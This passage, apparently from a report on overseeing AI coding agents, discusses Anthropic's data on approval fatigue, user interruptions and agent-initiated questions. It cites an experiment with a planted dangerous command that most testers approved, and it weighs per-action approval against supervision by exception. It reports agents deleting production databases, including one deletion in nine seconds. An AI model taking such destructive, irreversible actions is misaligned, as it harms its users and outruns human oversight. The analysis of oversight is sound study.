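| Stretches of work that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users approved fewer individual actions but stepped in more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures fit Anthropic's interpretation, but they don't show how many dangerous actions users stopped or missed, so they don't prove that the watching is effective. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with agents from the beginning.

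Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic considers such questions a useful form of oversight, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary ones or fail to stop at the right moment.

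Across nearly a million tool calls by other companies' agents using Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented it from inspecting the data by hand. In checks, Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% is probably too high. The data also covers only Anthropic's models, and nearly half of the tool calls involved software engineering, where people can check an agent's work more easily than in most fields.

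### Approving every action or supervising by exception

A big advantage of approving every action is that a person can stop a mistake before it does damage. Interrupting the agent while it is working may be too slow. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to read its explanation and react. Requiring approval also makes it clear who is responsible for an action.

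People stop reading approval requests, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. It reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users who approve most prompts aren't necessarily careless, because most commands are safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they pay more attention to decisions about the whole approach than to one command among hundreds.

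An experiment in the same article gives stronger evidence. A research company paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, who might be more careful. Another limitation is that Anthropic ran the study while deciding to make fewer approvals the default. But even if the true refusal rate were much higher, routine approval would still not look like a dependable safeguard. Willison, who writes independently about AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour.

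In the isolation example with $p = 30\%$, a reviewer who stops only 13.6% of unnecessary isolations is worth waiting for only if no more than about 3% of the loss happens during the wait. For a perfect reviewer, the limit is 23%. The 13.6% comes from a different task, but in any task a reviewer who approves almost everything adds delay and very little protection.

Supervising by exception means letting the agent act within set limits and involving a person only when something unusual happens. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people need to be able to monitor the work and intervene. The company benefits commercially when its agents can work longer without stopping, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its argument.

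This approach depends on somebody or something recognising the exception, whereas narrow permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. Bono's analysts often missed exceptions when the agent reported that an email was harmless. The agent that emptied a production database with `migrate diff` missed one too, and an approval prompt might not have helped, because the command looks harmless.

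The best division therefore depends on the action, so the ransomware incident needs more than one. The agent can check network traffic and copy the disk without asking. It should also disconnect the server by itself once $p$ passes the threshold, because minutes matter and the team can reconnect it. Wiping the disk should require approval from a person who has confirmed that the copy is readable. Reconnecting the server should also require approval, because the attacker may still have a way in. Replacing the operating system is less urgent and could break other software, so the agent need only recommend it. That leaves two approval requests, few enough for someone to read both properly.
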